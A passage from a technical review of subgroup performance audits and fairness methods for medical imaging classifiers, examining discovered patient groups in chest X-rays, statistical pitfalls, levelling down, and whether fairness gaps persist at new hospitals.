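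The algorithm learns the groups from 22,263 validation images and applies them to 22,281 test images, so it can't fit the groups to chance patterns in the test data. The original DOMINO also gives the mixture model the true diagnoses, which encourages groups with a single type of error, such as false alarms. Bissoto and colleagues left the diagnoses out, so the first four steps work on undiagnosed images. The fifth step still needs diagnoses. A hospital can place a new patient in a group immediately, but it calculates the group's accuracy from earlier patients whose diagnoses it knows.

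By contrast, Olesen and colleagues clustered the network's own embeddings in the audit that linked the sex gap to chest drains, treating diseased and healthy patients separately. They ranked the clusters by Brier score because they considered AUC a poor basis for comparing groups. To check their suspicion about ECG wires, they labelled only 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters rather than the whole collection.

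The network's own embeddings are a reasonable choice for finding spurious correlations, since a network that relies on a feature probably represents it. On chest X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that these embeddings were competitive with others at finding spurious correlations, but worse at finding rare groups and groups with many wrong diagnoses.

### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

The 15 discovered groups contained between 223 and 4,354 test images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 in the results table, although the abstract gives 0.90 as the upper end. For 17 groups taken from the records, Bissoto and colleagues report a range of 0.80 to 0.94. Sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 in the discovered groups and from 0.39 to 0.60 in the recorded ones. The table shows some of the discovered groups:

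| Group | Distinctive features | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | Positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, beam from the back, pacemaker, Pacific Islander | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, positive predictions, support devices | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| A0 | High body-mass index, men | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
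| A14 | Support devices | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| A7 | Beam from the back | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| All test images | – | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

To describe each group, the team compared its records with those of all other images. For attributes such as sex, they measured the difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, with Cohen's h:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

They kept differences of at least 0.3. If 59% of the other patients are men, a group reaches that level when about 73% of its patients are men. A group described as "men" therefore has a higher share of men than the other patients, but isn't necessarily all men.

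How the X-ray was taken explained the groups better than patient demographics did. The groups were most strongly associated with frontal or side views, the direction of the beam, and support devices such as tubes and lines. Sex had a mild association with five groups, and the only significant association with ethnicity was between A10 and Pacific Islanders. Some differences remained unexplained, such as the six-point gap in accuracy between groups A1 and A13, which had similar profiles.

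Sensitivity was only 0.10 in A0, the group with many men and high body-mass indexes. The margin of error, also 0.10, implies that the group contained only about 35 enlarged hearts, of which the network found three or four. In the records, sensitivity was 0.48 for all men and 0.47 for patients with a body-mass index above 40, both close to the overall figure. The network is therefore unlikely to miss nine in ten enlarged hearts among heavy men in general. The images in A0 probably share something else, and measuring sensitivity for every man with a high body-mass index would test this.

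### Tests with known answers

Bissoto and colleagues planted two artefacts in the X-rays, a hospital tag in the bottom left corner and a set of bright vertical lines, to see whether the algorithm could recover them. In the training data, each artefact appeared in 80% of the images with an enlarged heart and 20% of those without. In the test data, each appeared in half of the images regardless of diagnosis.

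The algorithm received no information about the artefacts, yet it formed separate groups for all four combinations of tag and lines. Accuracy in these groups was close to what the team calculated using the known artefacts. When the team grouped the images by lines alone, as if they didn't know about the tags, they missed a much larger gap caused by the tags. An earlier version of the study, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, also tested weaker links of 60% and 70%. At least one of its discovered groups matched neither artefact, which could reflect another weakness of the network.

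The planted links were very strong. If 15% of patients have an enlarged heart, about 74% of the training images with both artefacts show one, compared with about 1% of those with neither. Most real causes of failure would be less obvious. In a broader test of the original DOMINO, Eyuboglu and colleagues used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity to create 1,235 problems, each with a known failing group. DOMINO found the group in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that finding no failing group could give developers a false sense of security. *LADDER* (2024), which presents a later method, describes DOMINO's groups as often incoherent and reports that the precision of the groups found in medical images improved by 50% over earlier methods.

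A person looking at a discovered group can also draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023), 15 computer science students looked at sets of everyday photographs and described where they thought a network failed. The team then tested the network on other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if accuracy on them was at least 20 points below average. Of the descriptions based on groups from DOMINO, 73% were correct, compared with 35% of those based on random samples of the network's errors.

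Descriptions that fitted more of the images in a group were no more likely to be correct. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may collect a disproportionate number of the errors within a group, making the whole group look badly served. The same could have happened with the men in A0. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups. Doctors might do better with X-rays, but they too would need to test their explanations on images from outside the discovered group.

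### How clustering on predictions creates gaps

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that discovered groups expose larger performance gaps than recorded ones. The measured gaps are larger, but much of the difference comes from how the algorithm forms its groups.

In group A5, the clearest case, the network flagged almost every image, whether or not the heart was enlarged, which gave a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02. Its accuracy in this group is therefore close to 61%, the share of the group's patients who have the disease. Any group that contains only flagged images has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, however good the classifier is.

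Splitting the images by the network's answer produces a similar accuracy gap without using any image features. Based on the overall sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the network is right on about 58% of the images it flags and 91% of those it clears. This 33-point gap is slightly larger than the 31-point gap between the best and worst of the 15 discovered groups.

The 2025 study supports this explanation. The gap grew as the team increased γ, and they chose the value just before the groups became much less coherent. In a set of skin lesions, with γ = 50, they found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions that the network classified with only 5% accuracy. That is about 37 correct answers, so the network must have raised false alarms for at least about 680 of the benign lesions. The group may still be useful to investigate, but its low accuracy reflects how the algorithm collected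 false alarms more than how the network treats a recognisable kind of patient.

The team also repeated the chest X-ray audit with embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and text. The descriptions changed, and four groups were now linked to lung diseases. But one group again consisted mostly of positive predictions, with accuracy of 0.61, sensitivity of 0.96 and specificity of 0.10. Another again combined pacemakers, an X-ray beam from the back and positive predictions, which strengthens the evidence that the pacemaker group reflects something in the images.

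Differences in prevalence also affect accuracy:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

Prevalence ranged from 8% to 61% in the discovered groups and from 10% to 24% in the recorded ones. If sensitivity were 0.47 and specificity 0.94 in every group, accuracy would still fall from 0.90 at 8% prevalence to 0.65 at 61%. Differences in prevalence alone could therefore produce 25 of the 31 points.

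Sensitivity and specificity do not depend on prevalence in this way, and Bissoto and colleagues correctly use them to argue that prevalence can't explain everything. However, clustering on predictions still pushes the two measures in opposite directions. AUC does not depend on a threshold, but it can also fall when a group contains only similar scores. Suppose 60 of 100 diseased patients and 20 of 100 healthy patients get high scores, everyone else gets low scores, and the order within each band is random. The AUC is 0.70 overall but 0.50 within the high band. This could partly explain the low AUC in A5.

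The comparison with recorded groups is also uneven because those groups are often very large. Frontal X-rays, for example, make up 18,894 of the 22,281 test images, so their accuracy can't be far from the average. Accuracy varies by 16 points across the discovered groups without A5 (0.76 to 0.92) and by 15 points across the recorded groups in the table (0.80 to 0.95). A fairer comparison would combine recorded attributes, such as view, beam direction and support devices, into 15 groups of similar sizes.

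### Chance variation in small groups

Even if a network works equally well for everyone, its measured accuracy will differ between small groups. With an overall accuracy of 0.87, the standard error for a random group of 223 images is

√(0.87 × 0.13 / 223) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points

Such a group would usually have an accuracy between 0.83 and 0.91. The spread is much larger for sensitivity, which depends only on the 33 or so diseased patients. Its standard error is 8.7 points. The lowest and highest of 15 random groups are typically about 3.5 standard errors apart, which gives these gaps:

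| Images in each of 15 random groups | Gap in accuracy | Gap in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 223 | 8 points | 30 points |
| 500 | 5 points | 20 points |
| 1,485 (the average in the audit) | 3 points | 12 points |

Chance therefore cannot explain gaps of 31 points in accuracy and 88 in sensitivity, but it can easily distort comparisons between individual groups. For example, Bissoto and colleagues point out that sensitivity differed by 24 points between groups A4 and A14, which had similar profiles. Given the reported margins of error, the true difference could be from about 6 to 42 points.

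Chance also inflates summaries of the differences between groups, especially when some groups are small, as *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows. Since the inflation depends on how someone divides the patients, such summaries can't be compared fairly across different groupings. For the variance between groups, *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) gives a simple correction:

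corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error

Applied to the discovered groups, this removes only about 3% of the variance in accuracy. It removes about 30% of the variance in AUC for the 14 groups other than A5.

The audit's statistical tests account for chance by comparing each group with all other images and correcting for the number of comparisons. Accuracy differed significantly in 11 of the 15 discovered groups, specificity in 10, sensitivity in 7 and AUC in only one, A5. Among the 17 recorded groups, accuracy differed significantly in 8 and sensitivity in 6. The tests of sensitivity and specificity also account for differences in prevalence. None of the tests accounts for the effect of using predictions to form the groups, because a group of flagged images really does have a different sensitivity from the rest.

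*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) avoids this problem by clustering images without using predictions. It measures how much of each X-ray is coarse structure and how much is fine detail, then groups images with similar profiles. It compares these clusters with random groups of the same sizes and mix of diagnoses. For every number of clusters from 2 to 10, AUC varied more between the clusters than between the random groups, sometimes nearly twice as much. This is better evidence that a search can find real differences in performance.

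However, the clusters may have separated hospitals as well as kinds of image, since the test set combined four collections. For atelectasis, the AUC was 0.74 in one collection and 0.89 in another. In a separate test on pleural effusion, Halimi and colleagues used only NIH images and merged every cluster of fewer than ten images into one set of unusual images. The AUC was 0.645 for this set, while every group by age, sex or view had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.87. Because the set combines separate small clusters, it is hard to say what its images have in common.

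### The pacemaker repair trial

Bissoto and colleagues also tried to use a discovered group to improve the network. They noticed many pacemakers in A10, the group with the second-lowest accuracy, and suspected that the network treated a pacemaker as a sign of an enlarged heart. They labelled each image as inside or outside A10 and trained a new network with GroupDRO on those two groups. They chose its settings without using pacemaker labels.

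On the pacemaker cases, balanced accuracy rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. The team judged this on a set of 200 test images with pacemaker annotations. If half of the 200 patients had an enlarged heart, the standard error of one balanced accuracy would be

√( ¼ × (0.7 × 0.3 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

The 95% margin is therefore about 6 points for each network, and larger if the diagnoses are less evenly split. Testing both networks on the same images makes the comparison more precise, but a gain of 3.2 points is only about six images. If the networks gave different answers for 20 of the 200 images, the margin for the gain would be about 4.4 points, so the result would be consistent with no improvement. It would be convincing only if nearly every changed answer was a correction.

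The annotations come from *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023), whose experiments used images with and without pacemakers, so there may also have been fewer than 200 pacemaker cases. If only 100 images showed a pacemaker, the margin of error for each network would be about 9 points.

The choice of A10 is questionable too. Its accuracy was low, but its balanced accuracy was about 77%, compared with 70% for all test images, and its AUC was slightly above average. The pacemaker cases started at a balanced accuracy of 70.0%, the same as everyone else. Judged by balanced accuracy, neither group was badly served at the start. The trial also lacks a comparison with GroupDRO on a random group of the same size, so the gain could have come from the extra training or tuning.

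Weng and colleagues offer a more direct way to test the suspicion about pacemakers. They use an image-generating model to remove the pacemaker from an X-ray while changing as little else as possible, then check whether the diagnostic score changes. Removing the pacemaker lowered the score by an average of 0.40 when every training image with an enlarged heart had one, but barely changed it when only half did. An auditor could use this test on a finished network before deciding whether to retrain it, although the edit might also alter signs of disease.

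### Referral, recalibration and further imaging

Bissoto and colleagues propose that a hospital refer patients in badly served groups to a specialist instead of relying on the classifier. The hospital would assign each new image to a group and warn the doctor if the classifier's accuracy in that group had been low. It could do this even if nobody understood why. The team suggests that manufacturers could make this part of the monitoring that EU law requires for medical devices.

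Their examples include high-BMI men, because sensitivity was low in A0. But sensitivity alone is a poor guide to which patients a hospital should refer. Only about 8% of patients in A0 had an enlarged heart, and the network missed 90% of them, so about 8% of the patients it cleared had the disease. Across the test set, about 9% of cleared patients had it, so a specialist would find no more missed cases per X-ray in A0 than in a random sample of all cleared patients. In A9, sensitivity was much higher (0.59), but roughly 14% of cleared patients had the disease because it was more common there.

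Referring A5 patients to a specialist would mostly mean having the specialist check positive results, since the network flagged nearly everyone. That could still be worthwhile, because 39% of the group did not have an enlarged heart.

Other responses depend on why the network does badly on the group. If the cause is a characteristic relevant to the disease, such as age or body-mass index, Bissoto and colleagues suggest recalibrating the scores within the group. A hospital could do this without knowing the patient's attributes, because the image and the network's prediction determine the group. Recalibration can correct a poor threshold but can't improve how the network ranks patients within the group. It also requires enough diagnosed cases, and 35 enlarged hearts would give only a rough estimate of the right threshold for A0.

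If the classifier fails on a group because of how the images were taken, the suggested remedy is further imaging. For example, an X-ray taken with the beam entering from the front magnifies the heart, so a second image from another direction could settle a doubtful case. If the network relies on a misleading feature such as a pacemaker, the recommendation is to retrain it with the discovered groups. When no explanation is apparent, an expert should look through the images for something the records omit. If the expert finds nothing, developers can keep the group as a difficult test set for later versions of the classifier.

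## The cost in overall accuracy, within one hospital and at new ones

Retraining a classifier to protect its worst-served group can make it less accurate for everyone else. The loss in accuracy varied widely in the hidden-label trials, and adding CAPRA usually raised balanced accuracy. Whether a loss is unavoidable depends mainly on why the classifier did badly on the worst-served group.

### Levelling down and the Pareto frontier

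Suppose a majority group makes up 90% of patients and a minority the other 10%. Classifier A is in use, and developers could replace it with B or C:

| Classifier | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 88% | 20 points |
| B | 88% | 78% | 87% | 10 points |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | None |

Classifier C closes the gap by lowering the majority's accuracy by 20 points, without improving the minority's. Classifier B raises the minority's accuracy by eight points and lowers the average by only one.

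The change in the average depends on the sizes of the groups:

change in average = 0.9 × change for the majority + 0.1 × change for the minority

The minority has to gain nine points to offset each point the majority loses. If the groups were equally large, moving from A to B would raise the average from 80% to 83%. A method can therefore show no loss in average accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each group, even though it would lower the average among a hospital's actual patients.

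A classifier is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative is better for one group without being worse for another. A and B are on the frontier, but C is not, because A is just as good for the minority and far better for the majority. *MEDFAIR* defines the frontier this way, but some papers, including *Fair Distillation*, plot overall AUC against the gap between groups instead. Such a plot can make levelling down look efficient. C would count as one of the best available trade-offs because it has no gap and A and B both have one.

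Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, point out that developers can always make a classifier equal by making it worse for the better-served groups. With B, they could replace 26% of the majority's results with coin flips, which would bring both groups to 78%. *MEDFAIR* argues that such a change violates the medical principles of doing good and avoiding harm. It suggests judging diagnostic classifiers by their worst group, and prioritising equality when groups compete for something scarce, such as intensive care beds.

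### Which gaps leave room for both groups to gain

If standard training has already found the classifier with the highest possible average accuracy, raising accuracy for the worst-served group must lower it for another group, because the average can't rise any further. Both groups can therefore gain only if standard training has not reached that maximum.

When a patient group has too little training data, the classifier often learns that group's signs of disease poorly and makes more errors on its images. More images from that group, or better use of other groups' images, can reduce these errors without changing results for the majority.

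When a classifier relies on a spurious feature, the effect of correcting this on average accuracy depends on where the classifier is used. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients have either both a pneumothorax and a chest drain or neither. One network relies on drains and is right for 95% of these patients but only 40% of the others. A second network uses the appearance of the lungs and is right for 85% of both groups. At this hospital, the first network has the higher average accuracy, 89.5% compared with 85%. At a hospital where only half of the patients fit the pattern, the first network's average drops to 67.5%, while the second's stays at 85%. Switching to the second network therefore lowers average accuracy by 4.5 points at the first hospital but raises it by 17.5 points at the other, where men and women could both benefit.

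For other gaps, no training method can raise accuracy for the worse-served group. If other illnesses hide the signs of disease in many older patients, even an ideal classifier may reach only 80% accuracy for them, compared with 90% for younger patients. Training could close this gap only by making the classifier worse for younger patients. Improving accuracy for older patients would require a better image or a different test.

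A conflict also arises when similar images indicate different disease risks in two groups and the image does not reveal the group. Suppose 70% of patients with a certain kind of image have the disease in group A, but only 30% in group B. Flagging all of these patients is right for 70% of group A and 30% of group B, while clearing them all is right for 30% of group A and 70% of group B. A classifier that knew each patient's group could flag those in group A and clear those in group B, and would be right for 70% of each. This conflict should matter less when the group is easy to predict from the image (high subgroup separability), as in chest X-rays.

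### Two comparative studies from 2022

In 2022, two studies tested whether fairness methods do better than standard training on medical images. Zhang and colleagues used chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Their classifiers detected pneumothorax, fractures, or the absence of any abnormality, which the datasets label "no finding". They divided patients by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by four age bands, and compared standard training with nine other methods:

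- Two changed only the data. One drew equal numbers from each group, and the other trained a separate network for each group.
- Four pushed sensitivity and specificity to be equal across groups.
- Three aimed to help the worst-served group: GroupDRO, Just Train Twice and the adversarial reweighting of Lahoti and colleagues.

No method significantly beat drawing equal numbers from each group on any measure. Just Train Twice and adversarial reweighting, which use no group labels in training, seemed to produce worse and more poorly calibrated classifiers. The comparison is unfair to these two methods, because a hospital without group labels can't draw equal numbers from each group. But the team chose every method's settings by worst-group AUC on validation images, which also requires group labels.

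Zhang and colleagues then gradually strengthened the penalties in three of the methods that equalise error rates. With a strong penalty, the gaps in sensitivity and specificity disappeared, but AUC dropped and calibration worsened in every group. Whenever sensitivity rose, specificity fell correspondingly. This is worse than classifier C in the example, which left the minority's performance unchanged.

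Part of the gap between age groups may come from errors in the diagnostic labels, which a program extracted from radiologists' written reports. When a radiologist on the team reread 1,200 reports that the program had labelled "no finding", the label was correct for only 64.1%. Labels were least accurate for patients aged 80 and over, for whom the classifiers also did badly, and most accurate for those aged 18 to 40. Accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or ethnicity. The radiologist saw only the reports, so this check could not detect mistakes in the reports themselves.

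The second study, *MEDFAIR*, covered more kinds of image. It trained over 7,000 models with 11 algorithms on ten datasets, which ranged from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. The team ranked the algorithms on each combination of dataset and patient attribute. No algorithm had a significantly better average rank than standard training for worst-group AUC, the AUC gap or overall AUC.

The algorithms may still be useful despite this result. A ranking leaves out the size of each difference, and a dataset of 110 scans counts as much as one with hundreds of thousands of images. An algorithm that helps only with large chest X-ray collections could easily show no statistically significant benefit. *MEDFAIR* also suggests that many algorithms address a single cause of bias, while real datasets combine several.

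SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many points during training, had the best average rank for both worst-group and overall AUC. It was not significantly better than standard training either, but it needs no group labels. SWAD tended to raise AUC in every group, but the better-served group sometimes gained more, so the gap widened even though worst-group AUC improved.

The method of choosing a model made a clearer difference. *MEDFAIR* compared three ways of choosing among networks from standard training. One rule picked the network on the Pareto frontier with the highest worst-group AUC. Its average rank for worst-group AUC was about 1.5, significantly better than the 2.5 for choosing by overall performance, and it did not significantly lower overall AUC. Some protection may therefore be possible with little loss of overall AUC, but this rule needs group labels for the validation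 images.

### Training a model for each group

When one network serves every group, improving it for one group can make it worse for another. *Fair Distillation* tries to reduce this conflict by training a single network to imitate an expert for each group. The experts are separate last layers on a shared network. In the final training, imitation gets 95% of the weight, and a loss that balances accuracy and fairness gets the other 5%. The method needs group labels only during training.

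Two papers from 2026 keep separate models for use in the clinic. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking fairness in medical imaging*, argue that each group should get the most accurate model possible, even if a gap remains. Choosing the training images is difficult. On Fitzpatrick17k, accuracy for lighter skin (types 1 to 3 of six) was highest when they trained on types 1 to 4, and 2.1% lower when they trained on all six. For darker skin, training only on lighter skin worked better than training only on darker skin, probably because the dataset has many more images of lighter skin.

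Their method, SPARE, therefore uses every image to train each group's model but gives the images different weights:

weight = exp(−d), where d = ½ × distance to the diagnostic boundary + ½ × distance to the group boundary

Each distance measures the smallest change to the image that would change a network's prediction. An image close to the diagnostic boundary is hard to classify, so the model can learn more from it. The distance to the group boundary is zero if a group predictor assigns the image to the group, and small if it nearly does. With distances of 0.2 and 0.6, d is 0.4 and the weight is 0.67.

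The table gives F1 scores on Fitzpatrick17k and on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion images:

| Patients | Standard training | Separate models, own group's images only | SPARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger (ISIC 2019) | 0.743 | 0.749 | 0.780 |
| Older (ISIC 2019) | 0.758 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
| Lighter skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | 0.449 | 0.453 | 0.488 |
| Darker skin (Fitzpatrick17k) | 0.490 | 0.492 | 0.517 |

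Results improved for all four groups. Separate models without the weights barely helped, so having two networks instead of one does not fully explain the gain. The F1 gap narrowed for skin type but stayed about the same for age.

These scores apply only when every patient gets the right model. In practice, SPARE relies on a group predictor to choose the model, and Xu and colleagues do not report how much its mistakes would lower them. Networks cannot separate lighter from darker skin perfectly on Fitzpatrick17k, so some patients would probably get the wrong model.

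Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, add an explicit rule that no group may do worse than under standard training. Their method, FairSDE, works as follows:

1. Train a standard network on all patients.
2. Train a second network whose embeddings keep different groups and diagnoses apart, and give each group its own last layer.
3. Compare the two networks on each group's validation images, and use whichever is better for that group.

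The results on HAM10000 include two clear cases of levelling down by other methods:

| Groups | Method | Overall AUC | Lowest AUC in any group | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Standard training | 0.8407 | 0.8278 | 0.0276 |
| Men, women | FSCL+ | 0.8218 | 0.8176 | 0.0075 |
| Men, women | FairSDE | 0.8475 | 0.8348 | 0.0265 |
| Younger, older | Standard training | 0.8410 | 0.7513 | 0.1305 |
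| Younger, older | GroupDRO | 0.8292 | 0.7448 | 0.1223 |
| Younger, older | FairSDE | 0.8462 | 0.7603 | 0.1217 |

FSCL+, an earlier method that removes group information from the embeddings, almost closed the gap between men and women, but did so by lowering the AUC for both, from 0.8278 and 0.8554 with standard training to 0.8176 and 0.8251. GroupDRO narrowed the age gap about as much as FairSDE did, but it also lowered the AUC in both age groups.

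FairSDE avoided this, but its gains were small. In six tests on skin lesions, chest X-rays and glaucoma scans, it raised worst-group AUC by between 0.004 and 0.009. On the glaucoma scans, where the groups are of similar size, giving each group its own last layer on a standard network raised the lower of the two sexes' AUCs from 0.8054 to 0.8421, compared with 0.8120 for FairSDE. On HAM10000, that simpler approach lowered worst-group AUC.

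The no-harm rule applies only to the validation images. In one run on the glaucoma scans, it kept the standard network for one sex even though the new network did better on the test images. A small validation set could just as easily lead to a harmful choice. Tan and colleagues warn that the rule may fail if the patient population changes. The method also needs each patient's group at deployment.

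FairSDE can also choose networks to narrow the gap instead of raising the lowest AUC. In another run, this version kept the standard network for one sex, with a test AUC of 0.8202, although the new network reached 0.8313. This choice made the gap 0.0015 instead of 0.0095. Neither sex did worse than under standard training, but this was still a mild form of levelling down, because one sex went without a better classifier that the developers already had.

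### Over-diagnosis and under-diagnosis at one threshold

Groups with similar AUCs can still get very different results at a shared threshold, as they did with the cardiomegaly network. Suppose sensitivity is 90% and specificity 70% in group A, while sensitivity is 70% and specificity 90% in group B. The classifier then over-diagnoses group A, where 30% of healthy patients get a false alarm compared with 10% in group B, and under-diagnoses group B, where it misses 30% of diseased patients compared with 10% in group A. Comparing balanced accuracy would not show this difference either, because it is 80% in both groups.

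Kurian and colleagues designed a training penalty for this problem. It uses group labels for age, race and sex in training but not at deployment. In each batch, the algorithm finds the group whose diseased patients have the lowest average score, and the group whose healthy patients have the highest. It then penalises the network if the first group's diseased patients don't score clearly above all healthy patients, or if the second group's healthy patients don't score clearly below all diseased ones. For the diseased patients, the penalty is the following margin whenever it is positive, and zero otherwise:

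margin = log Σ exp(s) over all healthy patients + log Σ exp(−s) over the group's diseased patients

Here s is the network's output before the sigmoid function. The first term is a smooth version of the highest output among healthy patients, and the second is a smooth version of the negative of the lowest output among the group's diseased patients. If two healthy patients have outputs of −2 and 0.5 and two diseased patients have outputs of 1 and 3, the margin is −0.29 and there is no penalty. If the first diseased patient had an output of −1 instead, the margin would be 1.60. The smooth version lets several patients with low outputs affect the training, so a single unusual image has less influence.

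They measure disparity by comparing the lowest and highest rates in any group:

disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity / highest sensitivity + lowest false alarm rate / highest false alarm rate)

Zero means equal rates. For the cardiomegaly network, the disparity between White and Black patients is 0.37, although their AUCs differed by only 0.01.

Kurian and colleagues tested the penalty on 3,300 retinal thickness maps, to detect glaucoma, and on 82,282 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, to detect three conditions. The disparities are averages over age, race and sex:

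| Method | Disparity, retinal maps | Change in AUC | Disparity, chest X-rays | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.354 | – | 0.254 | – |
| GroupDRO | 0.323 | −0.011 | 0.163 | −0.008 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.273 | −0.061 | 0.156 | −0.015 |
| Kurian and colleagues' penalty | 0.226 | −0.006 | 0.127 | −0.007 |

The new penalty reduced disparity the most and lowered AUC by less than 0.01. Just Train Twice, the only method here that trains without group labels, reduced disparity at least as much as GroupDRO did, but lowered AUC about twice as much on the chest X-rays and more than five times as much on the retinal maps. Most disparities have standard errors between 0.03 and 0.05, so the ranking of the methods by disparity on the chest X-rays is uncertain.

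A ratio of rates would also improve if sensitivity fell in the better-served group and stayed the same in the other. The ratio is the same for false alarm rates of 1% and 2% as for rates of 20% and 40%, though the higher rates would affect far more patients. The small loss in AUC makes severe levelling down unlikely, but ruling it out would require the sensitivity and specificity of each group.

### Closing gaps at the original hospital

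*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) is the largest test of what happens when a fair classifier is used at a new hospital. Its 2023 version, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, describes 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR, covering every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four ways of dividing patients, six algorithms, twelve settings and three repeats. The algorithms were standard training, equal sampling of groups, GroupDRO, two kinds of adversarial training and an averaging method. In adversarial training, a second network tries to predict the patient's group from the embedding, and the main network learns to prevent this.

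Yang and colleagues compared patient groups by how often the classifier missed disease. For most tasks, this was the share of diseased patients it missed, and for the "no finding" task, it was the share of ill patients it declared healthy. With standard training, these rates differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 80 and over and those aged 18 to 40. In a smaller test on 6,800 retinal images, the age gap was 43 points and the sex gap was 3. On 32,259 skin images, the gaps were below 2 points.

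At the hospital that supplied the training images, closing the gaps barely lowered AUC. For cardiomegaly, models trained the standard way missed disease at rates that differed by 20 points between the oldest and youngest adults. GroupDRO and adversarial training could close that gap while keeping overall AUC similar. The pattern also held for worst-group AUC, for other diseases, and for the skin and retinal images.

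This result is compatible with what Zhang and colleagues found in 2022, although the two seem opposed. Equalising missed-disease rates at a threshold need not change how well a classifier ranks patients, so AUC can stay the same while other measures get worse. Yang and colleagues found that, for "no finding", models with smaller gaps in error rates had lower F1 scores and lower average precision, which measures how reliable positive results are across thresholds. These models also had larger differences in calibration between groups. The correlation between the gap in error rates and the gap in calibration error was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race.

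The conflict with calibration has a mathematical cause. Suppose the average score is s₁ among diseased patients and s₀ among healthy ones, and both averages are the same in two groups. If 40% of older and 10% of younger patients have the disease, a calibrated classifier must satisfy

0.4 × s₁ + 0.6 × s₀ = 0.4

0.1 × s₁ + 0.9 × s₀ = 0.1

because the average score in each group has to match the disease rate. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3 × (s₁ − s₀) = 0.3. The difference between the scores must then be 1, so every diseased patient scores 1 and every healthy patient scores 0. Only a perfect classifier can do that. A realistic one with s₁ = 0.7 and s₀ = 0.2 has an average score of 0.40 for older patients, which is correct, but 0.25 for younger ones, whose true rate is 0.10. A doctor who took these scores at face value would order too many tests for younger patients.

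### How gaps return at a new hospital

Classifiers often do worse outside the hospital where they were trained. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review, attributes this partly to differences in scanners, patients and labelling habits. Another review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that specificity fell by up to 24% at other sites, while sensitivity stayed above 85% in most of the tests. Averages like these do not show whether the loss fell on one group.

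Yang and colleagues tested their MIMIC-CXR models, from Boston, on five other chest X-ray collections: CheXpert from Stanford, two from Bethesda in Maryland, one from Spain and one from Vietnam. Models with a higher overall AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. Fairness transferred less reliably. For pleural effusion and age, models with small fairness gaps in Boston nearly always had small gaps elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For pneumothorax and combinations of sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of 16 combinations of task and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5.

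The gap at a new hospital depends on the original gap and on how much each group's results change:

new gap = original gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

One network trained on CheXpert misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. Training for fairness on CheXpert could not have prevented this, since there was almost no gap to close.

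The evidence on race is limited because only two of the collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, record it. Every result on how racial gaps transfer therefore comes from this one pair of hospitals.

### Does encoding less about the patient help?

Yang and colleagues then looked for a way to use only the original hospital's data to choose a model that would stay fair elsewhere. They kept the models whose overall AUC was close to that of the best standard network and tried eight rules for choosing among them. For each of 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute, they compared the chosen model's fairness gap with the smallest gap any of the models achieved there.

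Choosing the model whose embeddings contained the least information about the patient's group led to smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the algorithms, the simpler kind of adversarial training transferred best. These results fit Jones and Glocker's proof that removing group information can help only when the link between group and diagnosis changes, as it may between hospitals.

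The advantage over choosing by the smallest gap is less certain than the p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ that Yang and colleagues report. A rank-sum test on two sets of 42 values can't produce a p-value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵, even if every value in one set is lower than every value in the other. Yang and colleagues probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the results as separate observations. The 42 combinations also share models and patients, so they provide less evidence than 42 independent results would.

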